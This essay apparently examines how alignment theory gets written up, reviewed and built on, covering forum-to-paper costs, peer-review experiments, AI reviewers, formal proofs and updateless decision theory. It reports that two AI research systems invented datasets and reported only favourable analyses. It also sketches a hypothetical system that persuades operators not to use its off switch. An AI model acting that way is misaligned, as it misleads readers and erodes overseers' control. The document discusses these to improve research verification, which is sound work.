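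In *New paper* (2018), MIRI's announcement of the work, Garrabrant wrote that Manheim had helped him write up his taxonomy in more detail. Manheim estimated that turning it into a paper took the two of them and the people who helped edit it about 100 hours in total. They extended the argument to points on which Manheim disagreed, drew diagrams, typeset the paper and polished the text. They revised it three times after it first appeared in March 2018, most recently in February 2019.

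About 57 works had cited the paper by 2022. If the clearer version saved just two hours for each, the total would exceed the time spent on the conversion, though the forum post might have been enough for some of them. In April 2026 the economics index IDEAS listed six works that cite Manheim and Garrabrant. One is Manheim's own, but the others include a report on financial regulation for the European Systemic Risk Board and a paper about machine learning in nuclear power plants. IDEAS covers only part of the literature, but its list shows that the paper reached people who probably don't read alignment forums.

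Issa Rice kept a more exact record of the time spent on a paper about why people work on highly reliable agent designs, a branch of alignment theory associated with MIRI. Rice guessed that writing the original forum post had taken less than 20 hours, not counting reading and thinking done for a larger project. Rice logged 89 hours converting the post into a paper, and Manheim thought he had added another 20 to 60, so the conversion took at least five times as long as writing the post.

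The larger project, Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR), tried to map the main disagreements about dangers from advanced AI. Its summary report has seven authors, according to dblp, a computer science bibliography. The project had already taken 1,000 to 3,000 hours, and an editor compiled the existing posts into the report.

| Paper | Work before conversion | Extra work to produce the paper |
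|---|---|---|
| Goodhart's law | Well under 300 hours on the post, after much earlier thinking | About 100 hours |
| Highly reliable agent designs | Under 20 hours writing the post | 109 to 149 hours |
| MTAIR summary | 1,000 to 3,000 hours | A few dozen hours of editing, costing about $2,000 |

These are mostly one person's recollections, and the three papers needed different kinds of work. But they suggest that smaller projects don't take proportionally less work to write up. A team that has spent 2,000 hours on a problem will hardly notice a few dozen more, while someone with a good idea for a short post may find that a full write-up takes several times as much work as the post. Weak rewards should therefore discourage write-ups of short conceptual pieces most.

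Much of the extra time improved the papers. Manheim thought the additional writing, figures and citations were valuable, but not the change to a more scholarly style or the struggle with margins and drawing software. Better tools can remove only the work he didn't find valuable, so authors would still have to review the literature. Neel Nanda paid about $200 to have his grokking post typeset, far less than 100 hours of a researcher's time would cost. A LessWrong developer had nearly finished a tool for exporting posts as academic-looking documents, but shelved it after running into a problem.

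Not every post is worth writing up fully. Dan Hendrycks, another machine learning researcher, suggested that work that took less than about 300 hours probably did not belong on arXiv. The Goodhart post took less than that, so his threshold would exclude some useful papers unless it also counts years of earlier thought. An author may also reasonably wait for a theory to stop changing. One reader called ARC's original report on eliciting latent knowledge rambling and wondered whether something much better would replace it within two years. ARC later reorganised its agenda, so a polished paper on the first version might have quickly become outdated.

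### A write-up that nobody has reason to produce

An invented example with amounts of time of this size illustrates Manheim's argument. Suppose a theorist has posted a result that thirty other researchers need to understand. Writing it up fully would take 150 hours and save each reader 10 hours of working out what the post means. The theorist would get some credit and a few useful comments, together worth 40 hours of their own time.

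- Gain to the author = 40 − 150 = −110 hours.
- Gain to everyone = 40 + (30 × 10) − 150 = 190 hours.

The author does not write the paper, so thirty people spend 10 hours each, 300 in total, on a difficulty that one person could have removed in 150. The write-up would be worth producing for any audience of more than 11 such readers, because saving 11 readers 10 hours each would just offset the author's loss of 110 hours. The result has been public all along, so disclosure has not failed.

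To make up the missing 110 hours, a funder could pay for them, a journal could offer more credit, or an editor could take over at least that much of the work. Manheim did something like the last of these for Garrabrant and Rice, and received credit as a co-author. This works best when the editor already understands the idea, because an editor who has to learn the subject first may need more than 110 hours to do the same job.

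Whether a full write-up is worthwhile depends on how many readers there are and what they gain. Byrnes had sometimes read a neuroscience paper closely and then heard from its author that he might be the first person to do so, apart from collaborators and referees. With five careful readers instead of thirty, the write-up would save them 50 hours in total, 60 fewer than it took to produce. Even with thirty readers, if there were two chances in three that a better account would replace the result before anyone needed it, the expected saving would fall to 100 hours, slightly less than the time spent on the write-up.

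### When researchers care more about the mission than about credit

The author in this example ignores the readers' 300 hours. Many alignment theorists entered the field to prevent a catastrophe, so they should count time saved for colleagues as a benefit. When Manheim asked for whom authors thought papers were not worth it, another participant answered that they meant humanity, though some might be more focused on themselves. If so, concern for the mission could replace credit as an incentive and solve the public-good problem without a journal.

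Theorists who care about their readers may still decide not to write a paper, because they may believe their research time is worth more than their readers' time. Suppose one hour of the author's time does as much good as *w* hours of a reader's. Writing the paper takes a net 110 hours of the author's time, so it helps the mission only if 300 is greater than 110*w*, or *w* is less than about 2.7. An author who thinks an hour of new research is worth three hours of a typical reader's time will decide in good faith not to write the paper. This is roughly Byrnes's argument about opportunity cost, and it is stronger for the few people who can do research that nobody else can.

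The argument is also easy to abuse. Theorists usually enjoy research more than formatting references, and outsiders can't check their estimates of *w*. The readers who would gain most may also be people the author has never met, which was Krueger's reason for wanting papers. A theorist who asks only close colleagues whether a post is clear will hear from people who already know what it means. Mission-driven authors can therefore neglect write-ups because they honestly misjudge who their readers are.

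The mission gives theorists an incentive to share results, which academic science often lacks. A theorist who wants the problem solved has no reason to hide an intermediate result from a competent rival, since the rival might use it to solve the problem. In Boyer's and Heesen's models, researchers share intermediate steps only if they get credit for them. A researcher who cares only about the mission would share them without credit, unless sharing seemed dangerous or took too much time.

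Grants complicate this, because researchers who want to help humanity still need an income. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that having to show funders frequent results slows down the most capable people in a field without settled methods. They have to choose projects that they can explain soon as well as ones that matter. Another commenter agreed that researchers should be free to make progress without checking in at every step. Salaries that don't depend on quick results protect this freedom, but they also remove one of the few outside reasons to finish a write-up.

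### Withholding results for safety

A theorist may also keep a result secret because they care about the mission. MIRI's 2018 policy is the clearest case, but Soares gave more than one kind of reason for it. He feared that disclosing results could help somebody build a dangerous system, but he also said that explanations take time, which is only a reason not to write results up. The policy combined deliberate restraint with the problem Manheim described, and an outsider could not tell which of them had kept a particular result private.

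Soares promised a paper on his solution to the tiling agents problem, so he evidently did not consider it too dangerous to publish. The effort of writing it up seems to explain the delay better than caution does.

ARC likewise attributed the gaps in its public record to rapid progress rather than to caution. Researchers making fast progress have good reason to put off explaining it, and a small organisation with few outside readers will feel little pressure to write it up later.

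People may also hold back from publicising work they have already posted. When one forum author suggested in 2022 that more alignment reports should be on arXiv, a reader answered that people deliberately avoid publicising some reports so as not to speed up AI development. Anyone who searches only academic databases will miss those reports, even though they are public. Another commenter thought such dangers negligible compared with the benefit of reaching more researchers. Neither gave an example, and whether the benefit outweighs the danger must depend on the report.

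Companies tend to decide what to publish by subject. OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing but make it more important to share safety research. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally did not publish work on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up that work. Such a rule allows most alignment theory to be published, but a theorem about how networks learn might count as either safety or capabilities research. Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it left GPT-4's size and training method out of its 2023 technical report. A company that would lose money by publishing has reason to emphasise the danger, so its stated motive is weaker evidence than a nonprofit's.

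Views about timing have also changed. A participant in the discussion of Krueger's post wrote that the plan had always been to do the research first and tell the world when the time was right. He thought that time had come because dangerous AI now seemed close. Another comment, made about two years after the post appeared, reported significant movement towards academic publication. This suggests that researchers had mainly been putting off the work of explaining themselves, since safety concerns should have grown as more capable AI made dangerous insights easier to use. But new jobs and a larger academic audience could have produced the same change.

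### How to tell weak incentives from restraint

The two explanations imply different things about harmless results. If theorists withhold work only because it might be dangerous, they should write up everything else about as readily as mathematicians do. If the rewards for writing up results are too weak, harmless results should also remain in rough posts and private notes. A researcher could test this by asking independent experts to rate a set of results for possible misuse, without telling them which had become papers, and then comparing the ratings of those that had with those that had not.

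A funder could test this more directly by offering to pay for the write-up of any result whose author considered it safe. Many applications would suggest that incentives had been weak, since money does not make a dangerous theorem safer. If theorists with many private results declined, restraint would be a more likely explanation, though the offer might also have been too low. Manheim's work with Garrabrant and Rice was an informal version of this test. Both had ideas that were ready to become papers once somebody pushed and helped. But Manheim chose the two cases himself, and both ideas were already on a forum, so the cases are evidence about write-ups but not about undisclosed results.

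Private documents would provide further evidence. An organisation that withholds a result for safety may still explain it carefully to its own staff, because they need to use it. If the internal version is only a page of notes that its author struggles to follow, the main problem is the lack of a write-up rather than secrecy. Outsiders cannot inspect these documents, but a funder could ask grant holders to keep a dated, confidential list of unpublished results. They would record the reason for withholding each result at the time, because years later it is more flattering to remember that a result was too dangerous to publish than that they never explained it. Structural biologists already make confidential uploads to the Protein Data Bank before they publish.

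## Checking results without journals

A funder with a complete list of unpublished results would still not know which of them are correct. Journals try to address this with peer review, which catches errors, helps authors improve their work, and helps people who can't judge the work themselves decide what to trust. Forums can do one of these things without the others. For example, a commenter can point out a mistake in a post without vouching for the rest of it.

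### What forum readers already do

Forums catch errors mainly through comments. A reader who finds a gap in an argument can point it out below the post, where later readers will see it. But no editor asks anyone to review posts, so when a post has no critical comments, outsiders can't tell whether experts checked it and found nothing wrong or never read it.

Authors get much of their help before publication, by sending private drafts to colleagues. Around the start of 2023, one of the people behind LessWrong's yearly Review wrote *Review AI Alignment posts*, calling for better reviewing of alignment research. A commenter noted that the detailed review of a post had sometimes happened in a private document before the post appeared. Rohin Shah, who found public discussion burdensome, wrote that he too gave authors feedback on their papers in private, and that making it public would take perhaps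 ten times as much work.

Private feedback can catch errors and improve the work, but outsiders never learn who read the draft or what they objected to. The feedback also depends on which readers the author chooses. Criticism from people who think differently is uncomfortable and takes effort to address, so authors probably ask for less of it than they need.

Votes are easier for an outsider to read, but people can vote without checking anything. When volunteers asked in 2021 which posts to review, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo recommended the ones with the most karma, since flaws in popular posts matter most. He was using karma to estimate how many people a mistake could mislead, which is more defensible than using it to judge quality.

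The yearly Review comes closest to an organised check. LessWrong's users vote on which posts from an earlier year deserve attention, write reviews of them, and vote again. The delay lets reviewers consider what became of an idea. One author's review on the Alignment Forum's *Reviews (All Years)* page describes a paper whose main contribution was negative results about interpretability, and adds that the team gave up interpretability work a few months later, which a journal referee could not have known. But the reviews come too late to help readers who relied on a faulty post in its first year. A participant in the 2023 discussion suggested that reviews of a post's details are most useful soon after publication, and reviews of its overall importance two years later.

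### Three volunteers try peer review

In *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review*, Adam Shimi (2021) announced an attempt to give Alignment Forum posts something closer to academic review. He admitted that he usually commented on posts close to his own research, or used them as a starting point for his own ideas. With Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret, he planned to review a variety of posts in depth, ask authors and readers whether the reviews helped, and eventually write guidelines for an official process. An author with a polished post could then request a review and receive a tag showing that the post had been reviewed.

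Several authors volunteered their own posts. John Wentworth listed five that he wanted people to try to shoot down, and hoped readers would regard any that survived as more solid. He didn't want this treatment to become the default, because much forum research is half-formed ideas that need a more tolerant discussion. Another author needed help with clarity. He had co-written a post explaining why quantum computing was not a promising route to alignment, and readers kept asking him why he thought quantum computing was useful.

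The volunteers began with Kokotajlo's "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute". An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, so 12 more OOMs of compute is a trillion times more computing power. Kokotajlo described five ways to use that much compute with roughly the techniques of 2020 and asked how likely they were to produce AI that would transform the world. A well-known report by Ajeya Cotra had implied a chance of about 50%. Kokotajlo argued that anyone who thought the chance was much higher should expect such AI sooner.

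In *Review of “Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute”*, Shimi wrote that all three reviewers found the scenarios worrying. They complained that readers had to dig much of the argument out of the post's references. They mainly objected that Kokotajlo seemed to assume, without defending it, that a trillion times more computing power would soon be available. They also acknowledged that none of them had studied Cotra's report in full.

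Kokotajlo replied in the comments on the review that he had not assumed this and did not believe it. He was arguing that if a trillionfold increase would almost certainly be enough, then a millionfold increase was more likely to be enough than people thought. One of the reviewers reread the post and found he had misread a sentence, but he still objected that scenarios requiring a trillion times more power showed nothing about whether a million times more would be enough.

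Participants then argued about how probabilities should change when evidence rules out a possibility. One proposed a game with two fair coins. A player scores 1 if the first coin is heads, 2 if the first is tails and the second heads, and 3 if both are tails, so the chances are 50%, 25% and 25%. Learning that the second coin is heads rules out a score of 3. The chances of scoring 1 and 2 are then 50% each, because the coins are independent, rather than the 67% and 33% that come from scaling up the original chances in proportion. Similarly, evidence that a trillionfold increase would be enough need not proportionally raise the chance that a millionfold increase would be enough, although the participant who made this point thought that chance should still rise somewhat.

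The review failed as certification, because anyone who trusted it would have misunderstood what the post assumed. One of the organisers of LessWrong's Review later agreed that the main objection was unfair. The review was more useful for improving the argument. Kokotajlo learned that careful readers could misunderstand him, and the discussion exposed a premise about probability that the post had left unstated.

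Jérémy Perret wrote the second review, which covered Abram Demski's research agenda "Learning Normativity". Demski wanted AI systems to learn how they ought to behave from human feedback, even though they could not fully trust any of it, including feedback about how to interpret other feedback. His main example was learning a language. Perret objected that a language has no single standard of correct use, since journalism and fiction, for example, follow different norms. He also thought a technical section belonged in a separate post, and that Demski had not explained there why his requirements mattered for safety, though Demski did so in a later post.

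The volunteers had asked whether any alignment researcher could usefully review any other's work. Judging by these two reviews, a careful generalist can find unclear passages and missing premises, but may go wrong on an argument that depends on a long report they have not read. Before the reviews began, Collman had also warned that if reviewers favoured research agendas with clear and simple justifications, authors might avoid promising directions that were harder to defend.

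### Whether reviewers would catch anything

The 2023 call proposed using LessWrong's Review as a trial run for a proper alignment review. Its writer had hesitated to create anything more official because the field had few shared standards of quality. The writer said the wish for more review had come up in conversations with people including Shah and Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher. Both replied that they doubted a review would work.

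Shah had often complained that alignment posts were confused or stated their conclusions without arguing for them. But he wrote that reviewers could fix this only if they reasoned better than the authors, which he thought unlikely. He also expected reviewers to repeat old disagreements about whether a line of research was worth pursuing and to say little about the details. Shlegeris said he felt the same way.

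One reply was that reviewers don't have to be better than authors, as long as they make different mistakes. Suppose an author misses eight mistakes in a post, and each of two reviewers has a one-in-four chance of noticing any given one. If the reviewers notice mistakes independently, together they will find 3.5 of the eight on average (8 × (1 − 0.75²)), even if either would have made more mistakes than the author when writing the post. But if the reviewers share the author's assumptions, both may miss the same mistakes. Shah agreed that he had overstated his case but still predicted that reviewers would not catch the problems.

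Another participant suggested splitting each review into two parts, one on whether the research was important and one on its details. Shah answered that academic referees mostly focus on the details. They can because their field has already agreed on which problems matter. Alignment researchers have not, so their reviews easily turn into arguments about importance. Shah also thought few forum commenters knew enough machine learning to assess the details of a technical paper.

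He did see the value of a good detailed review. When a reviewer has pointed out where the evidence is weaker or stronger than it looks, a reader can act like the judge in a debate instead of searching for every weakness alone. He left open whether this would justify the reviewer's time.

Another suggestion was to publish the highest-voted posts alongside short statements from researchers who disagreed with them. Shah replied that everyone already knew the field was divided, and that identifying the disputed technical claims would help more. This is a good answer for people inside the field, but a funder or mathematician outside it may not know that half of the experts think a celebrated post makes no progress on alignment, and would learn this from the dissenting statements.

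### Two outside verdicts on MIRI's theory

Academic philosophers have sometimes reviewed theory that grew out of the forums. "Functional Decision Theory", by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, argues that people should choose as if they were settling what their decision procedure does wherever it is used, including in the mind of anyone who predicts them. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. It had already been through one round of revision, so the editors rejected it. Schwarz explained his verdict in a December 2018 blog post, "On Functional Decision Theory".

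Schwarz thought the paper made a significant point, but he found it unclear, poorly connected to the existing literature and weakly argued. He also thought its theory, functional decision theory, was wrong, and gave several counterexamples. In one, a man is glad to exist but knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed the theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the man might never have been born, so under the theory he should have them. Schwarz found this absurd, because the man already exists and having children will only make him miserable.

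A second paper about the theory, "Cheating Death in Damascus", fared better. Soares wrote it with Ben Levinstein, an academic philosopher, and *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the most selective journals in the discipline, published it in 2020. The title refers to a story in which Death, who predicts people's movements very reliably, tells a man in Damascus that they will meet the next day. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo, but once he decides on either city, he has reason to expect Death there and so to choose the other. According to functional decision theory, Death's prediction will match the man's decision either way, so he may as well stay in Damascus and save himself the journey.

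The two cases suggest that philosophy journals will consider ideas from outside academia if a paper meets their standards of argument and scholarship. Levinstein's knowledge of the literature may have helped, but the papers also differed in content and had different referees, so the comparison can't show why their outcomes differed. Schwarz's decision to publish his reasons was unusual and useful, because most rejected authors receive a referee's criticism privately and outsiders learn nothing from it.

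Funders sometimes need to judge research before any journal has reviewed it. In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked its technical advisers and outside academics to assess MIRI's research, and it published anonymised reviews of three recent papers. It concluded that the results were comparable to what an intelligent graduate student without much supervision might produce in one to three years. It had strong reservations about the research but still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because it thought the problem was important and knew of few others working on it.

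The foundation changed its view somewhat the following year, when it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. One reason was a very positive review of MIRI's "Logical Induction", a paper on how to assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The reviewer was a highly regarded machine learning researcher, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of comparable standing who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's work. Large grants can depend on one expert's opinion when a field has no established reviewers, although this paper was also much more substantial than those the foundation had assessed in 2016.

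### The case against review before publication

Remco Heesen, who modelled how credit leads researchers to share intermediate results, and the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright argued in "Is Peer Review a Good Idea?" that science should abolish peer review before publication. Researchers would post their papers in public archives as soon as they thought them ready, and others would comment on them. Journals could still exist, but they would choose the best papers from those already public. Heesen and Bright's argument calls into question whether the forums' methods are poor substitutes for a journal's.

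Ending peer review before publication would make results available sooner and save researchers much of the time they now spend refereeing and resubmitting. It would also change how they earn credit. Researchers now get some credit when a good journal accepts a paper and more later if other people find the work useful. Without journal acceptance, credit would depend more on how colleagues eventually judged the work. Heesen and Bright found little evidence that the benefits of review before publication outweigh its drawbacks.

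The Alignment Forum already works much as they propose, but with little of the later selection. Their scheme also assumes that people will read papers once they are public, which is reasonable in a large field. In a small one, the referees may be a paper's only careful readers. Without a journal's verdict, readers may also rely more on famous names, which Hill and Stein found to matter a good deal even in structural biology.

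### What experiments on peer review found

In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau (2026) reviewed 52 published experiments on peer review run at journals, conferences and funding agencies. The experiments mostly compare one way of reviewing with another, so they can't settle whether science would be better off without peer review, but they do show which parts of the job reviewers do well.

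Referees miss most individual errors. Editors of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* invented a trial of a migraine treatment, put 10 major and 13 minor errors into the manuscript, and sent it to their reviewers. The 203 reviews failed to mention 68% of the major errors. In a separate study, the medical journal *BMJ* planted eight errors in a real paper, and reviewers reported about two on average. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no detectable difference.

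Reviewers may have noticed more than they wrote down, since someone who has found three fatal flaws has little reason to list a fourth. Only 15 of the 203 reviewers recommended accepting the invented migraine trial. If an editor had picked three of them at random and followed the majority, the paper would have had about a 1.6% chance of being accepted. Reviewers can therefore protect outsiders from a bad paper reasonably well even when they miss many of its errors.

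Reviewers are much worse at ranking good work than at spotting clearly inadequate submissions, on which they agree much more. In 1981 the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole and their colleague Gary Simon published a study in which new panels reassessed 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation, half of which had won funding. The new scores correlated with the old ones at between 0.60 and 0.66, and the new panels would have reversed the funding decision on 25% to 30% of the proposals. Boudreau thinks this is about what one should expect, since experts judging work at the frontier of knowledge each know different parts of what is relevant.

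In a better-known and seemingly more damning study from 1982, the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted 12 published papers to the journals that had printed them, under invented names and obscure affiliations. Three journals noticed, and eight of the other nine rejected the papers. But Boudreau points out that these journals rejected about 80% of all submissions, and that affiliations such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential" may have made reviewers suspicious. The papers may also have seemed less original than when they were first submitted a few years earlier.

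Who reviews a paper affects the verdict more than the procedure does. Training reviewers and giving them written feedback hardly improved their reports, and paying them made them quicker but didn't change their judgements. Boudreau and his colleagues assigned reviewers to proposals at random and found that small differences in how close a reviewer's expertise was to the proposal moved scores by nearly a point. Shah's doubts were also about the reviewers. A journal for alignment theory would therefore gain more from finding the right reviewers than from copying an established journal's forms and deadlines.

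A 1977 experiment by the psychologist Michael Mahoney suggests why reviewers should not all share the author's outlook. He sent behavioural scientists versions of one paper with different results and the same hidden contradiction. About 71% of the reviewers noticed the contradiction when the results went against the paper's hypothesis, but only 31% did when the results supported it. These percentages are rough because Mahoney had only 67 reviews spread over five versions. Still, if a forum's voters and commenters mostly agree with each other, they should worry about errors in the posts they like.

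### When papers become cheap to write

All these experiments assume that writing a paper takes much longer than reviewing it. AI systems are changing that. *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review*, a conference tutorial by Khuong, Guyon and colleagues (2025), describes AI Scientist-v2, which proposes a hypothesis, runs experiments and writes a paper with little human help. In 2025, with the organisers' permission, its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, the machine learning conference. One received scores of 6, 6 and 7, high enough for the developers to call it the first AI-generated paper of workshop standard.

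A paper by an AI system can look sound despite serious faults in how the system produced it. Researchers who tested AI Scientist-v2 and another open-source system, Agent Laboratory, found that both had made up their own datasets and reported the results as if they came from the original datasets. Both also ran several analyses and reported the ones with favorable results. The researchers recommended that authors submit the system's code and a log of everything it did. This is less of a problem for theorems, because a reader can check a proof without knowing how it was found. But a system that picks easy benchmarks for its experiments might also pick definitions that make its theorems easy to prove.

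A small field could soon produce more papers than it can check. Suppose that 50 competent people can each check one alignment paper a month, or 600 a year between them. If the field produces 300 papers a year, each can have two reviewers. If AI raises this to 6,000, only one in ten can have a reviewer. Now suppose that 600 of the 6,000 are good, and that an automatic filter passes 90% of the good papers and 10% of the bad ones. It would pass 540 of each. The share of good papers would rise from a tenth to half, but there would still be nearly twice as many papers as the reviewers can check.

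When routine proofs are easy to produce, researchers have less reason to reward someone for being first with one, and more reason to reward whoever establishes which proofs are correct and worth using. Under the priority rule, the people who do this checking get little credit.

### What AI reviewers can do

AI systems could do some of the checking. In a summary of such experiments, the Alignment Journal calls the trial at the AAAI-26 conference the boldest so far. Each of the conference's 22,977 fully reviewed submissions received one clearly labelled AI review, without a score or recommendation. Producing all the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 a paper. Authors and reviewers filled in 5,834 survey responses comparing the AI reviews with human ones on a scale from −2 to +2. In the table, a positive number means the AI reviews did better.

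| Aspect of the review | Difference between AI and human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points nobody had considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Giving unhelpful or wrong suggestions | −0.11 |
| Making technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

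These are opinions, and people are poor judges of reviews. In an experiment that Khuong and colleagues describe, researchers padded reviews with repetition, and evaluators gave the padded versions an average score of 4.29 out of 7, compared with 3.73 for the originals. AI reviews tend to be long, so some of their advantage may come from a bias toward length, though respondents also complained that they were wordy.

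A test with planted errors avoids this problem. The AAAI trial team used a language model to insert mistakes into 120 accepted papers, producing 783 altered versions. Its system, which examined each paper in several stages, detected on average 21 percentage points more of the mistakes than a single request to a model did.

Only 13.8% of the human reviewers said an AI review had changed their evaluation. About 47% said the AI caught problems that people would struggle to catch, and 49% said it missed things that people would notice. The most common complaint was that it judged a paper's novelty and significance poorly. That is a serious limitation for alignment theory, where many disputes are about whether a concept is worth having.

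In a more modest trial at ICLR in 2025, an AI system checked randomly chosen reviews for vague comments, misunderstandings and rude language, and privately suggested changes to the reviewers. About 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, around 17 percentage points more than among those who received none. They adopted about two-thirds of the suggestions, and evaluators who compared the versions usually preferred the revised one. But the trial had no significant effect on which papers the conference accepted. In experiments without AI, Boudreau also found that changes to the review process often altered how reviewers behaved but seldom their verdicts.

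The Alignment Journal plans to start by using AI to find suitable reviewers and to alert editors to mistakes they can easily confirm, such as a false step in a derivation. Reviewers may also receive an AI report on the paper, but only after submitting their own, so that it does not influence their first impression. The journal is watching a proposal by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Xiaoli Xu to let an AI system settle disputes between authors and reviewers. They argue that judging an argument after hearing both sides is easier than writing a review, and much easier than writing the paper. The journal's team thinks the proposal is more promising for questions of fact than for questions of importance, which depend on experience that experts find hard to put into words.

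### What a formal proof can settle

Proof assistants, which are programs such as Lean, check mathematical work more strictly than any human or AI reviewer. They accept a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and axioms. The proof has to be in a formal language, and writing it used to take so long that few authors did it, but AI systems can now do more of this work. Once the program accepts a proof, referees no longer need to search it for gaps, whether a professor, an anonymous forum user or a language model wrote it.

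Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the author says it does. Suppose a theorist calls a system "correctable" if it meets three conditions, and proves that every correctable system lets people switch it off. If the conditions contradict each other, no system can meet all three. The theorem is then true and Lean will accept the proof, but the theorem doesn't apply to any possible machine. The theorist can rule this out by also proving that at least one correctable system exists.

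Further proofs would not show that the formal definition of "lets people switch it off" captures what people care about. A system that never blocks the switch but persuades its operators not to use it might still meet the definition. Readers have to find such problems by thinking about what could go wrong, and readers with different backgrounds will notice different ones.

Formalising an argument can help even when the conclusion is not a theorem, because the author has to state every assumption. Kokotajlo and his reviewers might have found their disagreement about probability sooner if he had formalised his argument. But Lean could not have resolved Schwarz's dispute with Yudkowsky and Soares, because a defender of functional decision theory can accept that it implies the man should have children and deny that this is absurd. Wentworth was "not just claiming that the proofs hold" when he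 invited people to attack his five posts, and he said they could object that his way of framing a problem was wrong or that a claim was true but useless.

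## Whether later work builds on earlier work

A result can pass every check and still contribute nothing to a field if nobody uses it. Progress is cumulative when later results use earlier ones, researchers stop relying on claims that have turned out to be wrong, and newcomers reach the current state of knowledge faster than they could by working everything out themselves.

An outsider can look for three signs that a field builds on its earlier work. The first is that later results depend on earlier ones. A theorem depends on an earlier one if its proof fails without it, but a paper that cites a post only to show that a topic is popular doesn't depend on that post. Citation counts don't distinguish between these cases. The second sign is that the field abandons its errors, which an observer can check by picking a refuted claim and seeing whether people still rely on it a few years later.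 The third is that newcomers produce original results quickly. This is harder to measure because they arrive with different training, but the time between someone's first reading in the field and their first original result gives a rough idea.

### What credit for novelty leaves out

The priority rule encourages cumulative work by making authors find out what others have done. To claim convincingly to be first, an author has to say what people knew before, and a referee who knows the literature will object to a false claim. The resulting citations credit earlier authors and show readers where to find steps that the paper leaves out. A forum author who only wants comments on an idea can post it without looking for earlier work.

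Under the priority rule, researchers get much less credit for explaining a known result, repeating an experiment or reporting that an approach failed. Someone who spends six months on a proof that doesn't work could save the next person that time by describing the attempt, but has no new theorem to claim credit for.

In 2017 the machine learning researchers Chris Olah and Shan Carter published "Research Debt" in the online journal *Distill*. They used the term for a backlog of poor explanations, half-digested ideas and bad notation, along with the number of papers a reader has to sort through. They compared learning a subject to climbing a mountain. If nobody builds a path, every later climber must repeat the whole climb before adding anything at the top.

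Suppose a newcomer needs a month to absorb each year's work in a field from the original sources. Someone who joins after fifteen years needs fifteen months to catch up, so a one-year grant would run out before they could attempt anything new. If good explanations cut that time by two-thirds, the newcomer would catch up in five months and have seven left for research.

### Updateless decision theory

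Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in a LessWrong post in August 2009, in response to Yudkowsky's early writing about his own decision theory. In most decision theories, an agent chooses the best action given everything it has learned. An agent following UDT instead takes the action it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, when it knew only that it might end up in this situation.

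In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) explain the difference with a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov had posted on LessWrong a few months before Dai's proposal. Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has just seen heads can only lose by paying, so under the two most popular theories it refuses. An agent that follows UDT pays, because before the toss a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 and refusing was worth nothing.

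Dai found a fault in his theory. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second, though it knows which press it is making. Pressing green both times earns $10, pressing red both times earns $5, and pressing one of each earns nothing. Dai's first version, now called UDT 1.0, chose each response separately. If the agent thinks it will press red the other time with probability *r*, it expects to earn 5*r* dollars from red and 10(1 − *r*) from green. It will therefore choose red whenever *r* is above two-thirds, although it would earn more by pressing green both times. In February 2010, six months after the first version and without a referee's involvement, Dai posted a correction on the forum called UDT 1.1, which chooses the whole policy at once and so presses green both times.

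Other researchers used the idea in several ways. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a version that searches for formal proofs of how much each policy would achieve. The proofs have to identify any copies of the agent in its surroundings, so the theory needs no separate method for finding them. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, cites forum posts on updatelessness as earlier work, though Garrabrant wrote several of them.

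*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes UDT and related theories using the same kind of causal diagram. To act as it would ideally have committed to act, an agent has to choose a rule instead of a single decision, and ignore its observations when choosing. In these terms, functional decision theory, as Yudkowsky and Soares originally defined it, combines updatelessness with an unusual notion of causality. Such clarification reduces research debt because newcomers can compare the theories without first learning the history and vocabulary of each.

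### The proof that took fifteen years

Much of UDT's appeal is that an agent following it should have no reason to change to another theory, a property decision theorists call reflective consistency. Causal decision theory, under which agents judge an action by what it causes, lacks this property in some puzzles about accurate predictors. An agent has a closely related property, tiling, if its earlier self would not want to modify its later self.

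In March 2025, more than fifteen years after Dai's first post, Demski and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had published a tiling theorem for UDT. They offered three, which they described as mathematical sketches. In another paper that year, Demski called these the first published proofs of UDT's reflective consistency.

The first theorem concerns UDT 1.1 and has a proof of a few lines. Suppose a robot could rewire its circuits to force itself to behave in a certain way later. It could instead pretend to rewire them and then behave that way by choice. Demski and colleagues assume that success depends only on outward behaviour, so the two policies are equally good. Any policy that involves self-modification has an equally good counterpart without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to self-modify.

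This has little bearing on trust, because UDT 1.1 makes every decision in a single calculation, so the agent has no later decisions to worry about. A real agent can't plan its response to every possible situation in advance. Demski and colleagues therefore went back to UDT 1.0, which chooses one response at a time. Their second theorem assumes there are no coordination traps like the buttons. They found this unsatisfying too, since it comes close to assuming that the agent makes good decisions.

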